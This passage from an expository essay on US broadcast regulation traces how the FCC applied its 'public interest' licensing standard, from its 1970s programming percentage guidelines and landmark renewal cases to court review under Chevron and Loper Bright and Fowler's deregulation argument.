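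The case of WGGR, a music station in Duluth, Minnesota, shows how little the procedure could require. The station had dropped all its public affairs programmes, saying listeners did not want breaks in the music. In its 1971 renewal application, it reused a survey from 1969 and proposed to meet the town's needs through short public service announcements. The FCC asked how these would deal with problems the station itself had listed, such as urban renewal, and threatened a hearing. WGGR offered half an hour of public affairs a week, and the FCC renewed its licence.

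### The percentage guidelines

Two commissioners, Kenneth Cox and Nicholas Johnson, had been asking for minimum figures since the 1960s. When the FCC renewed licences in bulk, they dissented and listed the stations that proposed less than 5 per cent news, 1 per cent public affairs or 5 per cent other informational programmes. In 1967, by Johnson's count, 39 of 265 stations up for renewal in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee planned to give public affairs less than 1 per cent of their time. He and Cox mainly wanted the FCC to ask such stations for an explanation. Commissioners Lee Loevinger and Rosel Hyde doubted that the FCC had the authority to judge applicants this way, and Loevinger objected that doing so would let government officials dictate taste. The FCC still had no minimum figures in 1973, when its chairman, Dean Burch, told a broadcasting audience, "You couldn't tell me. I couldn't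 tell you", about its renewal policies.

That year the FCC adopted numerical thresholds as part of a change in its internal procedures. The chief of the Broadcast Bureau, who renewed most licences on the commissioners' behalf, now had to send them any television application that proposed less than 10 per cent non-entertainment programming. The thresholds for radio were lower. In 1976 the commissioners added two more for television, 5 per cent local programming and 5 per cent news and public affairs combined. The percentages applied to the hours between 6 a.m. and midnight. Independent stations on the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band were exempt.

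| Type of programme | Guideline | Weekly time | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 5% | 6 hours 18 minutes | 54 minutes |
| News and public affairs | 5% | 6 hours 18 minutes | 54 minutes |
| All non-entertainment | 10% | 12 hours 36 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |

One programme could count in more than one row, so a local newscast of 54 minutes a day would meet both 5 per cent tests and supply half of the non-entertainment total. Religious programmes, including sponsored ones, could make up the rest.

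Suppose two stations passed both 5 per cent tests, but one proposed 13 hours of non-entertainment a week (10.3 per cent) and the other 12 hours (9.5 per cent). The staff could renew the first station's licence without showing the application to the commissioners, as long as nobody had complained and nothing else was wrong. The second station would probably get a letter asking how it planned to meet its community's needs. It could raise its figure or defend it, for instance by citing its finances or what other stations in the area broadcast. If the commissioners were not satisfied, they often had the staff write again. The FCC could not fine the station for missing the guideline, because it had never adopted the figures as a rule for licensees.

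In the 1970s, a review of this kind led the FCC to order an evidentiary hearing only once. WQAL-FM, a Cleveland radio station, had proposed 0.6 per cent public affairs and 2.3 per cent news, and did not change its plans after two letters. After the FCC ordered the hearing, the station raised the figures to 1.2 and 5.59 per cent. It also offered to move its public affairs programme from between 4.30 and 6.30 on weekend mornings to Saturday night and later on Sunday morning. An administrative law judge then renewed its licence for one year.

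The FCC estimated that a hearing would cost a station tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so stations had a reason to comply even with a guideline that carried no penalty. Its effect is less clear. Most stations met the guideline's figures, but Chamberlin suggests the figures were low enough that many may have done so without changing their programmes.

The FCC continued to deny publicly that it judged stations by percentages. In 1977 it rejected a proposal for formal percentages that would have given a television station that met them an advantage if a rival applied for its frequency. It said the percentages would artificially increase the time given to the programmes they covered, and that the parties would still argue about how to interpret the numbers. Meanwhile, its staff used percentages to decide which applications the commissioners should see. The FCC abandoned the guidelines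 for radio in 1981.

### Comparing the instruments

An agency can make an open-ended mandate more specific through general rules, policy statements, decisions in individual cases or informal pressure. The FCC adopted general rules for network contracts in the Chain Broadcasting Regulations, but it never adopted one for how much public service programming a station had to air.

| Instrument | Example | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
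|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Chain Broadcasting Regulations (1941) | Every station it covers | The agency must commit itself in advance |
| Policy statement | Blue Book (1946), 1960 statement | Nobody directly | It means little if licensing decisions ignore it |
| Case-by-case decision | *Great Lakes* (1929) | The parties | Others must guess how far the reasoning extends |
| Informal pressure | Staff letters in the 1970s | Nobody in law | Treatment is uneven and hard to challenge |

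The percentage guidelines fell between a rule and informal pressure. They were as precise as a rule, but they bound the FCC's staff rather than the stations, although stations treated them as requirements. The FCC adopted them with little or no public notice. If it had proposed a general rule instead, broadcasters and citizen groups could have contested the figures before they took effect, and the FCC would have had to defend numbers that, by some accounts, it had chosen arbitrarily.

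Individual decisions did little to clarify the standard. In the early 1970s, when citizen groups challenged licence renewals, the FCC told them that a station might fail the standard if it was not "sufficiently responsive" to its community or neglected a "substantial" number of problems. These terms were hardly more definite than "public interest". In the few cases that went to a hearing later in the decade, the result seemed to depend on the station's honesty. WSWG-AM in Greenwood, Mississippi, had promised 5.1 per cent public affairs programming but delivered 0.9 per cent, and had classified the "Miss Hospitality Pageant" as public affairs. It lost its licence after the FCC found that its managers had never intended to keep their promises. WJAM-AM in Marion, Alabama, had proposed 8.23 per cent and reported 2.34 per cent, but kept its licence because a judge found that it had made an effort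 in good faith. Judging stations by their honesty was a reasonable way to punish deceit, but it also made it safer for them to promise very little.

Informal pressure lasts only as long as the commissioners support it. In the early 1960s, when Cox ran the Broadcast Bureau and was not yet a commissioner, he wrote to television stations that gave less than 5 per cent of prime time to local live programmes and asked them to explain how their schedules served the public. Some of the stations and the NAB complained to the commissioners, who ended the practice.

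### Whether the FCC should have been clearer

In 1962 the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly complained that regulatory agencies had failed to define the standards they applied. Twenty years later Chamberlin reached a similar conclusion about the FCC, writing that it "does not have much to boast about". Between 1965 and 1976 the FCC issued about two inquiries, policy changes or explanations a year on public issues programming, but never reviewed all its policies on the subject together. It used words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "substantial" without saying what they meant in practice. Stations could not know what the FCC expected, and its staff could not tell when a station had fallen short.

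Chamberlin also thought the effort had achieved very little. In 1979 the average television station gave 4.5 per cent of its time to public affairs, and only 1.8 per cent to locally produced public affairs. He saw little increase in such programming after a decade of intense regulation. By one government estimate, AM and FM stations spent more than 18 million hours a year on the programme logs the FCC required.

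Chamberlin's evidence on results is weaker than his evidence on vagueness. The programme figures depended on stations' own classifications, and there was no unregulated group for comparison. Total non-entertainment programming increased in the 1970s, but he could not establish why. The guidelines gave television stations little reason to add public affairs programmes, since news counted just as well. He acknowledged that the FCC came closest to encouraging public affairs programming effectively in the mid-1970s, which was also when it was using numerical guidelines.

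The usual reply to these critics is that the standard was meant to be flexible, and Chamberlin himself says that Congress apparently wanted a flexible tool. This defends Congress's decision to write a broad standard better than it defends the FCC's practice of leaving stations unsure what the standard required. An agency that can make new rules as conditions change can also publish definite criteria and revise them later.

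The First Amendment and the ban on censorship gave the FCC a stronger excuse for vagueness, because the more exactly it defined good service, the closer it came to choosing programmes. Loevinger thought unsatisfactory programming a "small price to pay" for avoiding that. Chamberlin wanted any future regulation to measure only quantities. It would state what kinds of programme it required and how much of each, and officials would not judge whether the content was adequate. Penalties would be mild enough that officials would use them. This would remove much of the discretion, but someone would still have to classify programmes, for example by deciding whether a beauty pageant counts as public affairs.

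## Deciding on a single licence

The FCC applies its criteria to one application at a time. Section 309 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *47 USC 309*, sets out most of the procedure. For a renewal it works as follows:

1. The station applies four months before its licence expires, according to an FCC manual.
2. The FCC announces that it has accepted the application and waits at least thirty days.
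3. Any "party in interest" may file a petition to deny. It must allege specific facts that would make renewal contrary to the statutory test, and someone with personal knowledge must swear to them. The station may reply in the same form.
4. If the FCC sees no "substantial and material" question of fact and finds that the station meets the test, it renews the licence and briefly explains why it rejected the petition.
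5. Otherwise it orders a hearing on issues that it must specify in detail. The applicant normally has the burden of proof, but the FCC decides who bears it on issues raised by a petition.

Challengers therefore need good evidence before any hearing, when the station still holds most of the records. A typical challenge reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most licensing appeals, in *National Ass'n for Better Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978). The association had accused KCOP, a Los Angeles television station, of poor programming and broken promises, and the FCC had renewed the station's licence without a hearing.

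Under section 307 of the Act, the old licence stays in force until the case is over, which can take years. In the D.C. Circuit's *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), the renewal was due in 1968, but the FCC did not decide it until May 1973.

### Rival applicants for a new station

When two applicants want the same frequency, the FCC has to judge each application and also choose between them. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its existing station in Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause "intolerable interference" to each other. On the same day in June, it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and set Ashbacker's for a hearing.

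In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), Justice William Douglas held for the Supreme Court majority that granting Fetzer's application first made Ashbacker's hearing an empty right. The frequency was no longer available, so Ashbacker would in effect have to get Fetzer's grant revoked. Where two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC must give both a hearing before it grants either.

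Justice Frankfurter dissented. He thought the majority was treating the applicants like parties to a private lawsuit, although each was before the FCC only as a representative of the public interest. He presumed that the FCC had studied both applications and found Fetzer's clearly good enough to grant, and he saw nothing in the Act that required a joint hearing first. But his argument depended on the FCC having compared the applications carefully, and Ashbacker had had no chance to test whether it had.

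In *Ashbacker*, the Supreme Court required the FCC to compare competing applicants but did not specify what it should compare. Judge Friendly, whom Krasnow and Goodman quote, thought the public interest standard was "almost drained of meaning" when used to choose between applicants. In railway law the standard had helped an agency decide whether anyone needed a new line, but the need for a broadcasting station was rarely in doubt, and the FCC had to decide who should run it.

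The FCC tried to answer that question in a 1965 policy statement. It wanted to spread control of the mass media as widely as possible and to secure the best practicable service. Its main criteria were:

- how many other media outlets the applicant's owners controlled;
- whether the owners would work full-time in running the station, which the FCC called "integration" of ownership and management;
- the programmes the applicant proposed;
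- its past record in broadcasting, if that was unusually good or bad;
- how efficiently it would use the frequency;
- its character.

### Bechtel and the owner-manager criterion

Integration came to decide many of these contests. The D.C. Circuit's *Susan M. Bechtel, Petitioner, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) explains how the FCC scored it. Each owner who planned to manage the station earned points according to this formula:

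10,000 × ownership share × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

The applicant's score was the total for all such owners. Living locally, civic work and broadcasting experience could help an applicant, but they could not overcome a rival's lead of 1,250 points or more. A sole owner who promised a 40-hour week scored 10,000, and one who promised 36 hours scored 8,100. The first would therefore win the integration preference even if only the second lived locally and had broadcasting experience.

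Susan Bechtel was one of four applicants for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware. Her station would have reached 21 per cent more people than the winner's, but her application received little attention because she was the only applicant who did not propose an owner-manager. When she challenged the preference for owner-managers, the FCC told her that she should do so in a rulemaking. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in 1992. The FCC then required her to show that later changes in regulation had removed the basis for the policy, and ruled that she had not. In 1993 the court held that the preference was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the FCC had no adequate reasons for using it.

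The FCC had predicted that owner-managers would have stronger incentives to serve the public, take more interest in their stations and know more about their communities. The court found this implausible, but the FCC's bigger problem was that it had used the policy for 28 years without gathering any evidence that it worked. Bechtel challenged the FCC to name one winner who had kept to its integration plan for an appreciable time, and the FCC named none. Winners had to report any departure from their plans after the first year, but could then generally sell the station to an absentee owner.

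The criterion also rewarded pretence. Wealthy retirees promised to move to small summer towns in Delaware and work there, and best friends who owned a station together swore not to consult each other about it. In another case, a firm received full credit for a managing partner who had paid $10 for a tenth of the equity.

Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, doubted that any formula could pick good broadcasters for long. Applicants would adopt or feign whatever traits the FCC rewarded, and those traits would then become a worse guide to performance. He also accepted that service in the public interest might be impossible to measure, especially given the First Amendment. That is a good reason for an agency to be wary of scoring programmes, but it does not excuse the FCC's failure to check whether winning owners were still managing their stations after five years. It could have done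 so without judging what they broadcast. Someone drafting an open-ended mandate could require this kind of check on any indirect measure an agency uses.

Because the criterion came from a policy statement, which the FCC could adopt without public comment, the FCC had to be ready to defend it whenever someone raised a new argument. The ruling also cast doubt on other grants, including one that the D.C. Circuit sent back to the FCC in *Mazo Radio Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Congress has since substituted auctions for most comparisons between applicants for new commercial stations.

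### Viewers against a licensee

At renewal, the FCC can examine a station's record instead of having to predict its behaviour. Complaints about WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, went back to 1955. One said that the station had cut off a network programme that year featuring the general counsel of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and shown a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Another said it had broadcast a programme in favour of segregation and refused to give the other side time to reply. The station applied for renewal in 1958, and the FCC eventually granted the usual three years, treating its failings as isolated.

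WLBT applied again in 1964. This time the United Church of Christ and two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert Smith, asked the FCC to refuse. They had monitored a typical week of programmes. Black people were almost 45 per cent of the population in the station's main service area, but the petitioners alleged that WLBT gave them far less airtime than others and was generally disrespectful towards them.

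The FCC thought these were serious issues but would not let the petitioners take part as parties. It said that only people who faced economic injury or electrical interference had standing, and that viewers faced neither. It then renewed the licence for one year without a hearing, on condition that WLBT stop its "discriminatory programming patterns".

In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), Judge Warren Burger of the D.C. Circuit, later Chief Justice, rejected both decisions. He pointed out that, under the existing rules, a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances could object to the station's licence, but the station's audience could not. The FCC admitted that it could not monitor thousands of stations, and other broadcasters might not object because they preferred a weak competitor or hoped for the same leniency. Burger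 therefore held that the FCC must let responsible representatives of the audience take part in renewals, though it could make rules about which ones and how many.

The FCC feared that a "host of parties" would overwhelm it. Burger answered that the expense of taking part would keep the numbers down. He was probably right, but it would also keep out viewers with a good case who couldn't afford to make it.

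He also held that a broadcaster seeking renewal must, like a politician, "run on his record". The FCC could not renew WLBT's licence in the hope that the station would improve, particularly when the station denied having done anything wrong.

The FCC admitted the petitioners, held a hearing and renewed the licence again in 1968. Burger's court, the D.C. Circuit, threw out that renewal in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ* (1969). The hearing examiner had treated the viewers' representatives as plaintiffs who had to prove a case, although the station was the one applying for a licence. The court considered the FCC's handling beyond repair and told it to invite new applicants. A non-profit group took over the station in 1971.

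The public interest standard was broad enough to justify taking a station away from a segregationist licensee, but doing so took two appeals, which the petitioners paid for, and sixteen years from the first complaint. The FCC had been willing to renew the licence every time.

### Rivals against a licensee

A station could also lose its licence because the FCC thought a rival would be better. WHDH, on Channel 5 in Boston, belonged to the publisher of the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper and had been on the air since 1957. Its position was weak from the start, because the company's president had met privately with the FCC's chairman while the original application was pending. In 1962 the FCC gave it a licence for only four months, and rivals then applied for the channel.

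In January 1969 the FCC chose Boston Broadcasters, which had fewer other media interests and whose owners planned to take a larger part in running the station. The FCC gave WHDH no credit for its programmes because it considered them average. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1970, and WHDH lost the channel in March 1972.

The FCC said that WHDH's history made it a special case, but this did not reassure other broadcasters, many of which also belonged to newspapers or had absentee owners. In 1970 the FCC announced that it would prefer any incumbent with a record of "substantial" service. The D.C. Circuit struck down the policy a year later because it denied challengers the full comparison that *Ashbacker* required.

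The White House Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) then sent Congress a bill under which the FCC would consider a rival only if it could not find that the incumbent deserved renewal. The office argued that contests over individual licences were reshaping the industry in a "haphazard, highly subjective, and inconsistent manner", and that the FCC should make ownership policy through general rules. Congress did not pass the bill.

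The FCC instead protected incumbents through what became known as renewal expectancy, the credit a station earns for good past service when it faces a rival. Cowles Broadcasting, which held a television licence in Daytona Beach, Florida, had moved its main studio illegally, and related companies had been involved in mail fraud. Cowles also owned other media, and its owners were less involved in management than the challenger's would be. But the FCC rated its past service "superior", meaning sound and substantially above mediocre, and gave that enough weight to renew the licence. The D.C. Circuit upheld the renewal in *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982).

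There was a good argument for favouring incumbents. An incumbent has a known record, while a challenger offers only promises, and a station that expects good service to be rewarded has a reason to invest in it. But that incentive depends on the FCC being able to tell superior service from mediocre service, and the FCC had never clearly defined the difference.

Congress ended these contests in 1996, when it barred the FCC from considering other applicants until it had refused to renew the incumbent's licence. The current U.S. Code applies the same test to petitions to deny, so showing that someone else would do better doesn't help a petitioner's case. The change spared stations from being judged on criteria as poor as integration, but it also removed the challengers with the strongest financial reason to investigate an incumbent's record.

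### How often the FCC refuses renewal

Brotman writes that the FCC has historically granted renewals "with few exceptions". According to the Office of Telecommunications Policy, in 1973 the FCC was receiving about 2,700 renewal applications a year and had put off deciding some 140. Refusing all 140 would have meant refusing only about 5 per cent of a year's applications, and the FCC put off far more applications than it refused.

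A low rate of refusal might mean that nearly all stations served the public well, that the threat of refusal deterred poor service, or that the FCC would renew almost anyone. The stations with the worst known records are the most useful for deciding between these explanations. The FCC renewed WLBT in 1958 despite the complaints, and it renewed WTIX in New Orleans despite Commissioner Doerfer's objections to its programming. These renewals are hard to explain if the FCC was renewing stations because they had served the public well.

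There was some deterrence, but much of it came from the cost of a hearing, as with the Cleveland station WQAL. The White House office claimed that the threat of losing a licence affected stations' daily operations throughout the term, and worried that they would try to please the government rather than their communities. But it was arguing for its own bill, and its letter to Congress gave no evidence of how stations had changed their behaviour.

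When the FCC did refuse renewal, it often relied on faults that were easier to prove than poor service. WSWG in Mississippi lost its licence mainly for dishonesty. The FCC refused to renew WHBI, an FM station, because of numerous technical violations and because the owner had virtually abandoned responsibility for it, a refusal that came before the D.C. Circuit in *Cosmopolitan Broadcasting Corporation*. A station manager could reasonably conclude from such cases that it was dangerous to lie to the FCC or lose control of the station, but fairly safe to broadcast very little of public value.

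Refusal rates became even less informative in the 1980s, when the FCC adopted a renewal form about the size of a postcard. Krasnow and Goodman report that the D.C. Circuit upheld the form, ruling that the Communications Act did not require the FCC to ask about programmes. If an agency does not ask about service and nobody else complains, it will find few reasons to refuse anyone. It could learn more by closely examining a random sample of licensees at each renewal to estimate how many fall short.

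## Reviewing the agency's reading in court

In *Bechtel* and the WLBT cases, judges overturned the FCC without claiming to know which broadcaster would serve the public best. An appeal raises narrower questions. Judges now decide for themselves whether the FCC read the Communications Act correctly. They defer more to the agency on whether it reasoned properly in applying the Act, and set a decision aside on that ground only if it was arbitrary and capricious.

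The Radio Act of 1927 let the appeals court in Washington revise a decision of the Federal Radio Commission (FRC) and enter whatever judgment it thought just, so judges could in effect choose the licensee. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review one of these judgments because it considered the appeals court's work administrative rather than judicial. Congress then confined the appeals court to questions of law. The FRC's findings of fact became final if substantial evidence supported them and they were not arbitrary or capricious. In *Nelson Brothers* (1933), the Supreme Court confirmed that weighing the evidence was the FRC's job.

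### Whether the FCC read the Act correctly

In 1936 the Pottsville Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Pennsylvania. The FCC refused, partly because it thought the company lacked the money. An appeals court found that the FCC had misunderstood Pennsylvania law on this point and sent the case back. The FCC then decided to compare the application with two that rivals had filed later. The appeals court ordered it to reconsider Pottsville's application on the original record instead.

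The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Federal Communications Commission v. Pottsville Broadcasting Co* (1940). Justice Frankfurter held that the FCC had to accept the correction of its legal error, but that the appeals court could not control what the agency did next. Deciding who would best serve the public remained the FCC's job. He called the public interest standard a "supple instrument" for an expert body, and thought it was as concrete as such a complicated subject allowed.

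The Supreme Court was less deferential about the Act's meaning in *Sanders Brothers*, later the same year. The FCC had allowed a newspaper to build a station in Dubuque, Iowa, and an existing station across the Mississippi objected that the town did not have enough advertising for both. An appeals court held that the FCC should have made findings on this economic injury. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the licensing mandate gets its "meaning and contour" from the rest of the statute and its subject matter. Congress had not treated broadcasters as common carriers and had left them to compete. Harm to a rival therefore did not count on its own, though it could matter if the competition would leave listeners with worse service or none.

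The Court nevertheless let the injured station appeal, because a competitor might be the only party with enough at stake to point out the FCC's legal errors. The rest of the statute did not always give clear answers. The Court also wrote in *Sanders Brothers* that the FCC had no supervisory control over a station's programmes or business management, but three years later, in *NBC*, it upheld detailed rules about stations' contracts with networks.

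### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court set out two steps for judges reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute it administers. If Congress had clearly answered the question, judges had to follow that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible agency reading, even if they would have read the statute differently.

The Supreme Court abandoned this approach when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required some herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers they carried, although the statute did not say whether the agency could require this. Two appeals courts ruled for the agency, at least one of them because it found the statute unclear and the agency's reading reasonable. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion for the Court relied on the Administrative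 Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law".

A judge can still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. The FCC will seldom have that advantage with "public interest", because its leaders have changed their minds about the phrase so often.

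*Loper Bright* still leaves the FCC considerable discretion. The Supreme Court recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then has to work out how far the discretion extends and check that the agency reasoned properly within it. Roberts did not list "public interest" among his examples, but the phrase is at least as open as "reasonable". *After Chevron* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that *Chevron* was never the source of an agency's power to make policy choices that Congress had expressly delegated to it. The end of *Chevron* therefore matters most for disputes about what the standard covers. A judge will decide independently whether "public interest" covers a subject, but will usually leave it to the FCC to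 decide whether a particular town needs another station.

### The FCC's cases since *Loper Bright*

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, applied *Loper Bright* to the public interest standard in July 2025. Congress requires the FCC to review its media ownership rules every four years and decide whether they are "necessary in the public interest as the result of competition". The FCC had counted only broadcasters as competitors, leaving out Spotify and podcasts when it reviewed the radio rules, and cable and Netflix when it reviewed the television rules. Broadcasters argued that "competition" had to include those other media.

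In the Eighth Circuit's *Zimmer Radio of Mid-Missouri, Inc. v. FCC*, the judges first found that dictionary definitions of "competition" could support either side. They then read the word together with "public interest", which the Supreme Court had long treated as giving the FCC discretion, and concluded that the FCC had similar discretion over "competition". They upheld its definitions of both markets. This comes close to what *Chevron* would have produced, since the FCC won by offering a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word. But the court had to find the discretion in the statute and could not infer it from the ambiguity alone.

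The Fifth Circuit had taken a stricter view of the standard's limits two months earlier. In 2024 the FCC had told most broadcasters to resume reporting the race, ethnicity and gender of their employees, after a gap of 22 years, and planned to publish the figures station by station. It relied mainly on its duty to act in the public interest. In *National Religious Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the court held that this duty guides how the FCC uses the powers Congress has given it but does not add new ones. The FCC therefore needed a separate grant of authority for the requirement, and it could not point to one.

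The D.C. Circuit had ruled in 1998 and 2001 that some of the FCC's equal opportunity rules unconstitutionally pressured stations to take race or sex into account in hiring or recruitment. The FCC therefore promised to use the new figures only to study industry trends and report to Congress. That promise made it hard for the FCC to argue that it needed the figures for licensing, where its public interest authority was strongest.

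The Fifth Circuit reached this result without citing *Loper Bright*. It relied on older cases, including a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that "public interest" in the gas and power statutes did not direct the energy regulator to eradicate discrimination. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *Court Finds FCC Has No Authority to Require EEO Form 395-B* cautions that other appeals courts might not read the standard so narrowly.

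The FCC can also lose when Congress has given it a specific instruction. In 2021 Congress told it to adopt rules preventing discrimination in access to broadband based on income, race and other characteristics. The Eighth Circuit struck down the resulting rule, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026) reports. According to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court strikes down Biden-era FCC ‘digital equity’ rules*, the judges applied *Loper Bright*. The court did not base its decision on the public interest standard.

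A 2025 Supreme Court decision about unsolicited fax advertisements also lets district courts disagree with the FCC's interpretation of a statute when they decide private lawsuits, according to Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts*. A judge may therefore reject an interpretation that a company has followed for years.

It remains hard to predict when a court will find that Congress delegated discretion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the Supreme Court in July that federal courts "have struggled" with this question. The Chamber represents businesses that agencies regulate, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but *Zimmer* suggests the difficulty is real. The parties in that case disagreed about an ordinary economic term, and the FCC won largely because Congress had put "public interest" next to it.

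### Whether the FCC reasoned properly

Once a court accepts that the FCC had a choice, it reviews how the FCC made it. The main checks are these:

1. **Record.** The court looks at the evidence the agency had when it decided, including any public comments. Neither side can normally add new evidence on appeal.
2. **Relevant factors.** The agency must have considered every important aspect of the problem, and must not have relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
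3. **Reasons given at the time.** The agency must have explained how the facts led to its choice. Its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with better reasons that the agency never gave.
4. **Change of course.** An agency that departs from its earlier policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new one. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better. It must explain itself more fully if it is rejecting its own earlier findings, or if people have relied on the old policy.

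The leading case concerns a 1977 Department of Transportation order that required car manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. The department's traffic safety agency rescinded the order in 1981, before it took effect. The agency had learned that nearly all new cars would have automatic belts that people could easily detach, and it doubted that these would save many lives.

The Supreme Court set the rescission aside in *State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags, since its doubts about belts were not a reason to reject airbags. Five also faulted its reasoning about belts. An automatic belt stays fastened until someone detaches it, so evidence about how often people fasten manual belts was a poor guide to its use. Justice Rehnquist and three others thought the agency had explained its decision on belts adequately,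 and that a newly elected administration could reasonably weigh the costs and benefits differently. The Court required the agency to reconsider but did not decide that cars must have airbags.

Thirty years earlier, the Court had required similar reasoning under the public interest standard. Mackay Radio wanted to open radiotelegraph circuits to Portugal and the Netherlands, which RCA Communications already served. The FCC approved because it believed that national policy favoured competition. In *FCC v. RCA Communications* (1953), Justice Frankfurter held that this general preference was not enough to justify the approval. *Sanders Brothers* had found that Congress wanted competition in broadcasting, but radiotelegraph companies were common carriers in a closely regulated industry. The FCC had to conclude for itself that competition on these routes would do some good. Frankfurter did not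 require proof, because the benefits of competition are hard to forecast. The D.C. Circuit later required more in *Bechtel*, because the FCC had had time to check the prediction at issue in that case.

### How little evidence can be enough

In 2017 the FCC repealed two rules that limited common ownership of newspapers, radio stations and television stations, and relaxed a limit on owning several television stations in one area. It concluded that the changes were unlikely to reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities. The Third Circuit found the evidence for this too weak, because the figures on minority ownership were old and incomplete and the FCC had cited none on women.

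The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). Justice Kavanaugh accepted that the data were far from perfect. But the FCC had repeatedly asked the public for better evidence and received very little, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require an agency to conduct its own studies. The Court upheld the FCC's decision because the agency had made a reasonable prediction from the evidence it had.

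The television half of *Zimmer* shows that an agency can still lose under this lenient test if it justifies a rule poorly. The FCC had kept a rule that generally barred a company from owning more than one of the top four television stations in a local market. The Eighth Circuit accepted the FCC's reading of "competition" but threw out this rule. Bloomberg Law's *Eighth Circuit Nixes Some FCC Broadcast Station Ownership Rules* (2025) reports that the court did so because many of the FCC's reasons relied on outdated reports and conflicted with evidence the agency had received.

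The two outcomes are consistent, since predicting from thin evidence is different from disregarding evidence against the prediction. Together, however, they give an agency little reason to look for facts that might contradict its predictions. Its opponents have to find those facts, which is easier for a trade association than for a group of viewers.

### How well the method works

Reviewing an agency's reasons suits a standard like the public interest because judges can find flaws in the reasoning even when they cannot check the answer. The justices in *State Farm* could see without engineering expertise that the agency had not considered requiring airbags. An official who expects this review has to collect comments, answer the serious ones and write down an argument that a hostile reader will examine.

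But a court usually examines only the argument the agency presents, so a well-advised agency can decide first and then write a careful justification. Courts rarely find that an agency's stated reason was contrived, partly because the agency itself compiles the record that courts review. The Supreme Court did so in 2019, when it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. And when an agency loses because its reasoning was poor, it can often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

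Judicial review also comes late. The FCC began the review behind *Zimmer* in December 2018 and finished it five years later, under the threat of a court order. The Eighth Circuit ruled in July 2025. For much of that time, broadcasters were subject to a restriction the FCC could not justify. Litigation caused some of the delay, because the FCC reopened public comments in 2021 after the *Prometheus* decision. In *Prometheus*, the Third Circuit had delayed the FCC by repeatedly blocking its attempts to loosen the ownership rules, before the Supreme Court sided with the agency.

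An agency can also postpone court review by not making a final decision. Someone challenging a decision by the FCC's staff must ordinarily appeal to the commissioners before going to court, and the commissioners usually face no deadline. After the staff approved licence transfers for the merger of the station owners Nexstar and TEGNA, competitors asked the commissioners to intervene. In *Commentators Point to Loper Bright in Coming Fight Over FCC, FTC*, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, complained that the commissioners had done nothing for weeks while the merger went ahead, and that the FCC maintained the competitors could not yet go to court.

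The Fourth Circuit was less willing to wait for the agency in 2026, according to a case summary on law.co. FCC staff had issued a notice about giving political parties and joint fundraising committees the lowest advertising rates. The challengers appealed to the commissioners, heard nothing for two months and went to court. The judges took the case because the notice was due to take effect before the November election. An open-ended mandate could make such early review the normal rule by treating an internal appeal as refused if the agency has not decided it within a fixed time.

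## Changing the meaning without changing the words

In 1980 a commercial radio station had to keep detailed programme logs, survey its community's problems and limit its advertising. It could expect questions from the FCC if its news and public affairs fell below the staff's guidelines, and it had to air opposing views on public controversies. By the end of 1987 the FCC had abolished all of these requirements, along with most of the equivalent ones for television, while the licensing test in the Communications Act stayed the same.

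The process began before Mark Fowler, the chairman most closely associated with it, took over in 1981. Krasnow (1982), in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, sums up three successive chairmen by their slogans: "reregulation" for Richard Wiley, "deregulation" for Charles Ferris and "unregulation" for Fowler, who also supplied a theory.

### Fowler and Brenner's argument

In September 1981 Fowler told a broadcasting audience that regulating stations as trustees was "Big Brother" and had to stop. The next year he and his legal assistant, Daniel Brenner, made the case at length in a law review article, *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation*. Put together from the speech and from Krasnow and Goodman's summary of the article, the argument runs roughly like this:

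1. The trustee model depends on a scarcity of frequencies, and new technology has made that justification untenable.
2. "Public interest" is vague, and using it to restrict programmes abridges broadcasters' rights under the First Amendment.
3. Stations have to compete for listeners and viewers, so they have good reason to find out what people want.
4. What people want to hear and watch is what the public interest consists of. In other words, the public's interest defines the public interest.
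5. The FCC should therefore defer to broadcasters' judgement about how to compete, and regulate only when the market has clearly failed, not whenever it might.

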